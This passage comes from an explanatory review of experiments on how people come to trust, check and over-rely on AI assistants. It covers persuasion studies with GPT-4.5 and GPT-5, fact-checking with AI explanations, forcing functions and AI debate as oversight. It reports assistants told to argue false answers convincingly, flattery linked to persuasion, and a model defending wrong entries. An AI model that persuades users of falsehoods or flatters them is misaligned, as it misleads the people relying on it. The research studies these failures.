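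This result also complicates the paper's conclusion that trust in AI "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". The first two experiments fit that conclusion, since students without feedback followed the assistant about as often as those who had seen it get everything right. But students in both experiments were unsure of their own answers, so there was little room for trust to increase. When students were confident in their own answers, seeing the assistant proved right seems to have made them more willing to give those answers up.

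After a conversation with the assistant, 42% of students switched, compared with 17% after a hint. It's less clear whether conversations also teach people more about an assistant's reliability. A good record raised the success rate of conversations by 46 percentage points and of hints by 19, but the main test, which compared odds, found no reliable difference between these effects. The record had a larger effect in conversations on the other measure, the change in students' confidence, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.049). The simplest explanation is that students learned whether the assistant's answer was a useful signal, and that its arguments persuaded them separately.

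During the first four rounds, students who talked to the assistant without feedback resisted many of its false claims. When it disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if the answer was true and 48% if it was false. But those who had resisted false claims trusted the assistant just as much in the last round. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. That would be reasonable on these questions, because 45% of the answers that students and other participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

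### People as advisers

In the fourth experiment, the advisers were either GPT-5 or other participants, who were US adults. The advisers were right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone they advised received feedback. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person, but 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 realised it was an AI.

Across all conversations, participants ended up choosing GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human advisers' answer 65% of the time. In the last conversation, where the adviser always disagreed with them, a perfect record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped the human advisers.

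| Adviser | Followed after a perfect record | Followed after being right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

Participants remembered the records of both kinds of adviser about equally well. But after a perfect record, they rated GPT-5's reliability at 5.4 out of 7 and the human advisers' at 4.3. One possible reason is that people expect software to behave consistently, so they treat its past accuracy as a better guide to its next answer. Another is that the human advisers often explained correct answers badly. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One said that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A participant who hears that and then learns that the adviser's answer was correct might well think the adviser was lucky.

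### Where true claims had the advantage

To test whether the truth was more persuasive, Jones and colleagues combined the AI conversations from all four experiments. They used only first and last rounds in which the adviser's record couldn't have affected the comparison. This left 677 conversations where the assistant disagreed with the participant.

People adopted 82% of true answers and 60% of false ones in first rounds, compared with 81% and 78% in last rounds. Confidence probably explains much of the difference, because all the first rounds used questions people felt sure about, while many of the last rounds used questions they didn't. The statistical model estimated the gap between adoption of true and false answers at about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the increase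 came from people whose original answers were right, who were harder to mislead the more confident they were.

This kind of truth advantage helps people keep true beliefs they already hold, but does little for someone asking about an unfamiliar subject. It would seldom have helped even these participants, because only about 12% of their original answers were both confident and correct. They gave 21% of those answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of these confident answers were wrong.

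The truth advantage also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, students who saw one-line hints and got no feedback were no more likely to accept true hints than false ones (25% compared with 32%). Talking may bring out the weaknesses of a false position. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, so it reaches half its final size on day nine. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it conceded the correct answer in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in the fourth experiment, although the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then. If newer models are better at defending false positions, the truth advantage could shrink.

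In the fourth experiment, human advisers won 65% of last-round disagreements when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%. The gap between truth and falsehood was larger for human advisers, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two gaps differ.

Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first but no better at resisting the assistant's persuasion. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Flattery, especially in the assistant's opening message, was associated with more successful persuasion, though the researchers didn't randomise flattery.

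The assistants were assigned answers to argue for, so the results may not apply to ordinary mistakes. The first three experiments used students at one American university and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the fourth had no comparison group without feedback. Participants earned nothing for correct answers. Repeated use consisted of five short chats in one session, so the results can't show what people learn from a year of daily use. They are good evidence that people need outside information to recognise an assistant that is always wrong, at least on questions where their own confidence is a poor guide.

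### A month of help with fake news

Even if people don't learn when to trust an assistant, they might pick up its methods and get better at judging claims themselves, or lose practice and get worse. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* by following people for four weeks. They recruited 105 people from the United States and the United Kingdom. After 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, 67 remained.

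Participants completed three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the truth, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help. The researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so participants had little reason to learn to doubt it.

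The chatbot raised participants' accuracy on the items they discussed by an average of 21.3 percentage points. When participants started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations. But their accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in week four than in week zero.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but the comparison was between judgements people made just after talking to the chatbot in the first and last sessions. Accuracy at the start of each session, after two weeks away from the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial loss of skill or with none, but they show no sign of improvement.

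The larger fall came almost entirely from fake items. Accuracy on these dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. Participants seem to have become worse at telling the two apart in those final judgements. If they had only become more willing to call everything real, they should have got more of the real items right.

The chatbot may not have caused this decline. The study had no control group that judged the same news without AI, so we can't rule out boredom or a harder set of fakes in the last session. Tiredness could also explain why people did worse at the end of a 40-minute session than at the start of the next one. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may have contributed and that a control group would help. They also cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using AI, which makes a loss of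 skill more plausible but doesn't establish it here.

Participants' own accounts are hard to interpret. The researchers classed 27% as "progressive learners", who came to feel that the AI was teaching them, and suggested that these people were getting worse without realising it. But with only four new items per session, the study could hardly measure whether any one person had declined. The categories are also loose. The paper quotes one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" first as an example of growing scepticism and later as an example of growing dependence.

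The researchers used an AI model to classify the chatbot's behavior in each conversation and compared the results with people's accuracy on fake items. People did better on their own afterwards when the chatbot had asked guiding questions, such as which details they could verify (a correlation of 0.29), and worse when it had asked how confident they were (−0.42). While the chatbot was still helping, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy, if anything. Danry told MIT News that systems that "tell" encourage reliance, while those that "ask" help people learn.

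The evidence for this is thin. The counts in the paper imply that the correlations rest on only 48 cases. The researchers examined 21 strategies, so about one would be expected to reach significance by chance, and the result for guiding questions was only just significant (p = 0.047). The chatbot also tried to correct people who were wrong and reinforced the judgement of people who were right, so its strategy may partly reflect how well someone was already doing. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversations. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to assign some people to a chatbot that asks guiding questions and others to one that gives answers.

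The study suggests that learning the right answer isn't enough to teach someone how to find it. In most conversations, the chatbot steered participants towards the truth after they had made their own judgement, so they got a kind of feedback. But it did the searching for them, and four items every two weeks is very little practice.

### Feedback in ordinary use

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get ground-truth feedback, in which they learn the correct answer after giving their own. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, so they are badly placed to notice errors. Advice about money, diet or careers may take years to prove right or wrong. Even then, the outcome has many causes, so someone who follows an assistant's advice and doesn't get a job can't tell whether the advice was to blame. Some questions, such as those about history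 or relationships, may never get a definite answer.

People can also take a harmless outcome as confirmation when it is almost no evidence. Dan wrongly believed that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and he became more certain after taking both for a week without a bleed. Suppose the combination raises the chance of a noticeable bleed in a given week from 1% to 3%. A week without one is then 97% likely if the combination is dangerous and 99% likely if it isn't. If Dan had started with a 50% estimate that the combination was dangerous, that week should have lowered it to about 49.5%.

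Feedback is also lopsided, since users may eventually suffer for following a wrong answer but often never find out that they rejected a right one. For instance, a user who ignores good advice on saving tax pays a little more each year and may never learn that the advice was right.

Even with good feedback, users are slow to learn how reliable an assistant is when it is only sometimes wrong. They can spot one that is always wrong after a few questions, but one that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting five answers in a row right, and a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right. A user who finds out whether an answer was right only one time in ten needs about 200 questions to see 20 results. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. Even a long record gives her only an average, which may hide the subjects where the assistant is weak.

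Programming is one of the exceptions. If an assistant's code calls a function that doesn't exist, the programmer runs it and sees an error message within seconds. She can connect the failure to a particular answer and try again. Over a few weeks, she might learn that the assistant handles common tasks well but often makes mistakes with a less popular library. That would help her judge which answers to trust, as well as how much to trust the assistant overall.

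Users get quick feedback on advice about cooking times, because they can see whether the potatoes are soft. Programmers also find out quickly when code crashes, but code that runs, and even passes a few tests, can still be wrong, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. A programmer who asks for a function that calculates loan repayments will notice a wrong repayment only if she knows roughly what it should be.

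A user can get better feedback on an assistant by asking it about things she already knows. In Pescetelli and Yeung's terms, her own accuracy on these questions is close to 100%, so nearly every disagreement exposes an error by the assistant. A pharmacist could learn a lot about an assistant in an afternoon by asking it about drug interactions, but Paula would first have to look up the answers.

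## What checking achieves

Someone who looks up an assistant's answer can still end up believing something false, sometimes because the search misled her. The examples of the rule for deciding whether to check assumed that a check would catch an error 80% or 90% of the time. Whether a real check does that well depends on how reliably the user chooses what to test, finds evidence, judges whether the evidence bears on the claim, and revises her belief. If she gets each of these four steps right 90% of the time, provided she got the earlier ones right, she catches about 66% of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If she gets the judging step right only half the time and the others right 90% of the time, she catches about 36%.

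### A real source that doesn't support the claim

Suppose an assistant says that windmills "will never generate as much energy as was expended to build the structures" and links to a passage by a professor. The link works and the passage is real, but it doesn't support the claim. It says that a badly placed windmill may never repay the energy used to build it, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The quoted wording comes from a meme that misrepresents the passage. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a similar claim in an experiment on fact-checking.

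A user who has heard that AI models invent references might click the link, see that the passage and the professor who wrote it are real, and stop there. She would miss the assistant's mistake, which was about what the passage says.

Even if she compares the claim with the text, she may find only part of the evidence. Searching the page for "never" takes her to the words about badly placed windmills, and she may not read on to the good sites. Searching the web for the assistant's wording may bring up copies of the meme. Software that fetches evidence also misses things. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used a program that picked the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim. For 18.5% of the claims, those paragraphs lacked at least one sentence that a reader needed.

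The links that AI assistants give vary in quality. Ouyang and Narechania rated 1,517 references that nine AI systems gave in July 2025. Those from Qwen, a Chinese model, averaged 3.22 out of 4 for the authority of the source but only 2.27 for accuracy, partly because invented references and dead links automatically got the lowest accuracy score. The scores don't show whether a page supported the assistant's sentence, since the relevance rating measured only whether the page fitted the topic.

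Next, the user has to judge whether the passage supports the assistant's claim. According to the passage, some windmills may never produce as much energy as it took to build them, while the assistant said that windmills never do. The two sentences share most of their words, so a hurried reader could easily think the passage confirms the claim.

If she notices the difference, she still has to decide what to believe about windmills, because the misquotation removes a reason to believe the claim without showing that the claim is false. Better evidence comes from a second document in Warren and colleagues' materials, which says that making a turbine doesn't take more energy than the turbine produces over its working life. If a turbine takes three years to produce the energy used to make it and runs for 20, it produces more than six times that energy. But she would go too far if she concluded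 that every windmill produces as much energy as was used to make it, because the original passage says that some may not.

### Explanations that people can test

An AI explanation could make these steps easier by pointing to the evidence and showing how it bears on the claim. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments. If an AI system says there is a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check, unless the system highlights a route for her to trace. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science where finding a solution may take exponentially long but confirming one is quick.

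They also point out a limit of the maze example. If the highlighted route runs through a wall, the person knows that this route fails, but another route might exist. She has refuted the AI's evidence but not its answer, like the reader who discovers that the professor was misquoted.

Most explanations in earlier experiments worked differently. A system that classified a hotel review as fake might highlight the words that most influenced its classification. The reader can't use those words to find out whether the writer ever stayed at the hotel. Fok and Weld think it makes little difference to her decision whether such an explanation faithfully describes the system's reasoning.

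To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five cases, and in all five the pair did better. They judged that it didn't in the other 24. Of these, 21 showed no gain, and three showed a gain that the explanation may not have caused, since people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The split is suspiciously clean, given that Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves, after they had come out. Whether an explanation "allows verification" is also partly a matter of opinion, so later experiments are a fairer test.

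Si and colleagues ran one of the first experiments with a chatbot. They gave 80 people claims that other people had written to be hard to judge, half of them true. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third saw the claims with a short explanation that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had written from the same paragraphs. Two more groups saw other combinations. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

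| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were as accurate overall as people who read the paragraphs, and they took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had read nothing. They also spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Many said that an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was faulty. If they had accepted every ChatGPT verdict, they would have scored 78%, four points more than they did.

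This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since the explanations described the evidence but readers couldn't compare the description with the paragraphs. The study had only 16 people in each group, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. A better model would be wrong less often, so its bad explanations would do less harm, but they would be no easier to spot.

### Source, passages or explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison. An AI model had filled in a table of facts from three articles about threatened species, and 162 people judged whether each of its 15 entries was correct. About 30% of the entries were wrong. For example, one article reported that giving predators other food had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the table entry gave a 35% rise in breeding success. A third of the people could open the whole article, another third saw the three paragraphs that best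 matched the entry's wording, and the rest saw an AI-written explanation of the entry.

The table shows the results. The rates for right and wrong entries follow from the overall accuracy and acceptance figures, so they are approximate.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
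| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right entries accepted (H) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong entries accepted (F) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in errors caught is large. People who read explanations accepted well over half of the wrong entries, while those who read retrieved paragraphs accepted about a fifth and took only eight seconds longer per entry. Irons and colleagues conclude that retrieved paragraphs are a good compromise between speed and accuracy.

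In signal detection terms, the rates in the table give a d′ of 1.8 to 2.0 for all three groups, so the explanations seem to have made people readier to accept both correct and incorrect entries without much changing how well they told them apart. If the rates stayed the same, explanations would produce the highest accuracy once the AI was right more than about 82% of the time. But readers would still miss 60% of the errors, which matters if a single error has serious consequences.

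Even that d′ may overstate how well the readers could spot wrong entries. The researchers had asked the model to justify each entry, but for some of the wrong ones it explained why the entry was incorrect. People who then rejected the entry may just have been following the explanation. The readers trusted the explanations no more than other participants trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they rated their trust in the AI that had filled in the table at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

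The kind of entry mattered too. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with explanations. The three paragraphs in an explanation can miss something that a summary should include, and people who had only those paragraphs tended to reject entries they couldn't fully confirm. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result makes sense because one sentence can confirm a location, while confirming a list means looking through everything that might belong on it.

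These figures describe people who opened the material, because Irons and colleagues excluded most cases where someone hadn't. The researchers also asked only whether an entry matched its article, so a reader could judge every match correctly and still pass on a mistake in the article itself.

### Explanations next to the evidence

Explanations did no measurable harm in an experiment by Warren and colleagues, who gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage and two documents that participants could click to open. The verdict was right for half of the claims. Participants could use the verdict or "do more research". One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw no explanation.

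Overall, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The rates were similar in all three groups. With an explanation of the verdict, people used 39% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 36% without one.

Participants also read far more than people usually do. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. It probably helped that the documents were on the same screen and that the task was to judge evidence. Explanations replaced some of this reading: 83% of the group without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups with them.

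Warren and colleagues say that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI successfully. The experiment can't show this, because everyone had access to the evidence and there was no group that saw the verdicts without it. Choosing to do more research also isn't the same as rejecting a verdict, since a person may suspect an error or just want to know more. The 27% of correct verdicts that people didn't use therefore aren't all underreliance.

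The experiment suggests why explanations were harmful in some studies and not in others. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the explanation replaced the article. In this one, it quoted documents that were one click away, so a reader could compare the two. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Similarly, in Si and colleagues' study, people who saw both the explanation and the Wikipedia paragraphs relied less on wrong explanations than those without the paragraphs, but they were no more accurate than people who had the paragraphs alone. On this evidence, an explanation next to its source is fairly safe, but it doesn't help readers catch errors they would have missed with the source alone.

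The researchers had removed the names of the sources from the documents. Some participants found and opened this evidence but judged its reliability by appearance, especially by whether it included statistics. One said that "actual numbers and data from respectable sources" would usually persuade them, although nothing on the screen showed whether a source was respectable.

### Questions about videos

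*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) compared people who looked at the source with people who didn't when an AI assistant gave them wrong answers. The 917 participants answered nine questions about online videos on the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask the assistant, which had access to the videos. For some of those with the assistant, it gave helpful answers to the first six questions and plausible wrong answers to the last three.

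The researchers recorded whether each person watched more than half of the segment containing the answer. The table gives accuracy for the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes.

| | Watched the segment | Didn't watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| With the helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| With the deceiving assistant | 81% | 17% |

Looking at the source seems to have protected people well. Those who watched the segment lost about five points to the deceiving assistant, while those who didn't lost more than 30. But people chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful or less trusting to begin with.

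Watching also wasn't always a check on the assistant, because some people watched first and may never have needed its answer. For the longer videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the segment on 9.9% of questions when it was helpful and 13.8% when it was deceiving. For videos under a minute, the figures were 7.9% and 15.7%. So a few people seem to have become suspicious, but most didn't. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceiving or absent.

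The honest assistant saved people about a quarter of their time on longer videos, and those who didn't watch were nearly as accurate as those who did, so skipping the video seemed sensible. After six good answers in a row, they had no warning about the next three. Similarly, students in Jones and colleagues' experiments gave up their own correct answers in favor of those from an assistant that had been right every time before.

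This was also an unusually easy check. The questions were about the content of the videos, so people could get the answer by watching the right few seconds. They didn't have to find a source, decide whether it was reliable or work out whether it applied to their question.

### When searching makes things worse

Evidence from the open web is harder to handle. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments testing the common belief, on which there was little evidence, that searching online makes people less likely to believe false news. In one experiment, 3,006 people rated recently published stories, and those encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. If 30 in 100 people would have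 believed a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after being encouraged to search. The other experiments gave similar results.

The proposed cause is a failure at the step of finding evidence. Aslett and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality information. A recent false story may have few corrections yet, so a search for its details can lead to other unreliable sites repeating it. In Goldman's terms, sites that repeat a story whether or not it's true are non-discriminating reflectors, and three of them provide no more evidence than one. A reader who doesn't know this will count them as three confirmations. Drawing on the same research, Yazan and colleagues add that people with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

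Aslett and colleagues found that searching consistently raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, as well as increasing belief in falsehoods. The evidence of an effect on true stories from mainstream sources was mixed. Looking up a story from an obscure site may therefore have made people more likely to believe it, whether or not it was true.

Another study found the opposite effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and their rating of the speaker fell too. People had doubted these videos from the start, and the study compared the same people's ratings before and after the search, so some might have changed their minds anyway. But the subject probably explains part of the difference in results. Once several conspiracy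 videos about a pandemic have circulated, a search can find a great deal published by health agencies and newspapers, which isn't true of a story that appeared yesterday.

A person who checks an AI answer may be in either position. Ruth's question about ibuprofen and warfarin has a settled answer that appears in leaflets and on hospital websites. Someone checking an answer about a company's new investment fund may find a few news items that all copy one press release.

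### Asking another AI

A second AI assistant is the easiest source to consult, since the user only has to paste in the question. How much she learns depends on whether the two assistants make the same mistakes. Suppose she asks 100 yes-or-no questions and each assistant gets 90 right. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about one question. If the second assistant repeats six of the first one's ten errors, they will both be wrong on six.

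| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| Only her usual assistant right | 9 | 4 |
| Only the other assistant right | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 98.8% | 93.5% |

If the assistants' errors are independent, disagreement alerts her to nine of her usual assistant's ten mistakes. If the assistants tend to make the same errors, it alerts her to four, and an answer they agree on is only slightly safer than an answer from one assistant. In both cases, disagreement shows that at least one assistant is wrong, but she needs other evidence to tell which.

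Errors are more likely to be independent when they are slips, such as a garbled date or an invented court case. Even the same model can give different answers to one question. Yazan and colleagues got both the right and the wrong answers for their experiment by asking GPT-4.1 the same questions repeatedly, so a user who asked twice might have noticed that the answer changed.

Errors are more likely to be shared when they come from the sources or from an easy misreading of the question. In that experiment, one question asked which country has the most forest per person. French Guiana has more than any country, but it's a French territory, which chatbots sometimes overlook. Another question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The answer is a tigress from Champawat in India, but an assistant that misreads the question will answer "the mosquito". The researchers found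 that chatbots and the AI summaries in search results were prone to the same kinds of confusion, so a user who got "the mosquito" from one could easily get it again from the other.

This makes one of their findings puzzling. People who visited more AI tools were more accurate, but visits to ordinary websites didn't predict accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that consulting other AI tools could be another way to verify answers.

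The details don't support much confidence in that advice. When the chatbot was right, one standard deviation more visits to AI tools went with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer. When the chatbot was wrong, which is when a check is supposed to help, the odds were only about 1.1 times as high, and the figure for ordinary websites was almost the same. Either result could easily be due to chance. Perhaps a second AI often repeated the correct answer and stopped people from abandoning it. That would be useful because it reduces underreliance, but it wouldn't help people catch the chatbot's errors.

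People who generally used more AI tools did better overall, but a given person was no more accurate on questions where she opened more AI pages than usual. If second opinions were the reason for the better results, she should have been more accurate on those questions. The people who sought them may have differed in some other way, such as being more persistent. However, comparing each person with herself is a weak test here, because many people never opened another AI tool and so contributed nothing to it.

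The result for ordinary websites is also hard to interpret. The chatbot's wrong answers came from misleading search results, so on questions chosen this way, visiting a website could confirm an error as easily as correct it. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, and Yazan and colleagues think one page agreeing with the chatbot was often enough to satisfy them. The result therefore doesn't show that a good website is a worse check than a chatbot.

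How a user asks for a second opinion also matters. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each entry and say whether it was correct, but the same model wrote both the entries and the explanations, and it was instructed to justify each entry. It often defended false entries, even though it was given the whole article and had got all 15 facts right when the researchers asked for them plainly. A user who writes "explain why this is correct" is likely to get an explanation even if the claim is false.

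Asking for objections instead creates the opposite problem, because an AI that can find fault with any answer is as uninformative as one that agrees with every answer. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by counting proposed missions as visits and by saying that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim. Readers who saw both cases relied less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate than readers of the Wikipedia paragraphs. The objection about the moons is easy to dismiss because 14 is more than 13, but a patient who asks for objections to the advice about warfarin would have to look up most of them.

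## Assistants and interfaces that help people check

A patient who wants objections to an assistant's advice has to think to ask for them and then judge whether they are any good. Designers can do some of this work for the patient by changing when an answer appears, marking its doubtful parts, having another system argue the opposite case, or training the assistant to write answers whose mistakes are easier to see. A test of any of these changes needs to include right answers as well as wrong ones, to show that the change doesn't just make people more suspicious.

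### Answering before seeing the advice

Medicine and aviation use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. The usual version for AI advice makes users give their own answer before seeing the AI's. They can then compare the two, and a disagreement may make them look more closely.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 people. For each pictured meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The forcing versions made people answer first, hid the suggestion until they clicked a button, or made them wait 30 seconds for it.

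The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient. The last row is an estimate that follows from the first two.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing helped people resist the AI's mistakes, but their accuracy seems to have fallen by about five points on the meals the AI got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the rate of following wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

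People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but no more mentally demanding. The waiting version added six minutes to a block of 12 meals. The three forcing versions didn't differ measurably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before seeing a draft, some people answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort, while asking both kinds brought no extra benefit. Satisfaction ratings are a poor way to choose between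 these designs. People still thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, and Buçinca and colleagues had found that the people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three designs meant to force people to think before accepting AI recommendations failed to reduce the bias those recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

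In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, forcing can increase a person's motivation to think but not their ability. Most people know something about which foods are starchy, but Paula would be guessing if she had to say whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin before seeing the assistant's answer. If the answer differed from her guess, that would give her little reason to doubt it. A prompt that sent her to the leaflet would be more useful. The MIT study of fake news offered some tentative support for prompts like this, which ask people what they could verify.

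### Uncertainty, warnings and highlights

An assistant that says when it is unsure helps the user decide which answers to check. In the earlier example of 100 questions about medicines, a user who looked up only the 50 answers the assistant was unsure about could find 30 of the 35 errors.

Showing people how uncertain a model is can lead them to check less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered difficult medical questions with the help of a language model. The model showed its uncertainty about its whole response, each step of its reasoning, or individual words. When it showed uncertainty for each step, people did fewer internet searches and checked fewer of the links it provided. They seem to have relied on the uncertainty shown instead of checking for themselves, which works only if the model is less confident in the steps it gets wrong.

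One of the ordinary versions in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment showed an explanation and, whenever the AI was uncertain, its confidence as a percentage. The researchers did not detect any improvement in how well people did compared with those who saw only the explanation.

General warnings are even less informative, because they apply equally to every answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of using language models for health information lowered people's trust in the models. But people who saw a warning were about as confident in their decisions about relying on AI as people who didn't.

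Highlighting draws attention to the most important words, which should make it quicker to compare a text with its source. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed 338 people AI-generated health information next to its source text, varying whether the information was correct and whether critical parts were highlighted. Highlighting raised trust by an estimated 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.62 to 0.92), so the effect could be zero or fairly large in either direction.

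Trust is also an awkward measure of whether highlighting works, because a perfect highlight would raise trust in correct information and lower it in incorrect information, and these changes could cancel out on average. A better test would count how many correct and incorrect claims people accepted, with and without highlights.

People in the experiment generally trusted correct information more than incorrect information, but the gap was about 0.4 points smaller for each extra point on a scale of self-reported dependency on generative AI. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that dependency makes people worse at telling the two apart. But they measured dependency instead of assigning it, so it is also possible that people who find health information hard to judge depend on AI more.

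A highlight can also mislead if it marks the wrong words. In the windmill passage, highlighting the sentence about badly placed windmills would draw the reader's attention away from the sentence about good sites, which exposes the assistant's mistake.

### Two systems on opposite sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers, each tries to expose flaws in the other's case, and a human judge decides which is right. The proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute. If one system told Tom that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin because the two drugs work differently, its opponent could point out that the argument leaves out ibuprofen's effect on platelets, which Tom could then look up.

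*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results on debate, which were mixed. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that short debates didn't help judges answer questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used debaters who could read a story that the judge couldn't see, and found that judges did better with a debate than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

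Kirchner, Chen and colleagues point out in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) that the arguments in these experiments consisted mainly of verified quotations from the story. That probably explains much of debate's success. If a debater quotes a line that contradicts its opponent's claim, and the judge knows the quotation is real, the judge has evidence beyond the debater's own assertion. When debaters and judges have the same information, debate hasn't consistently done better than letting judges answer directly.

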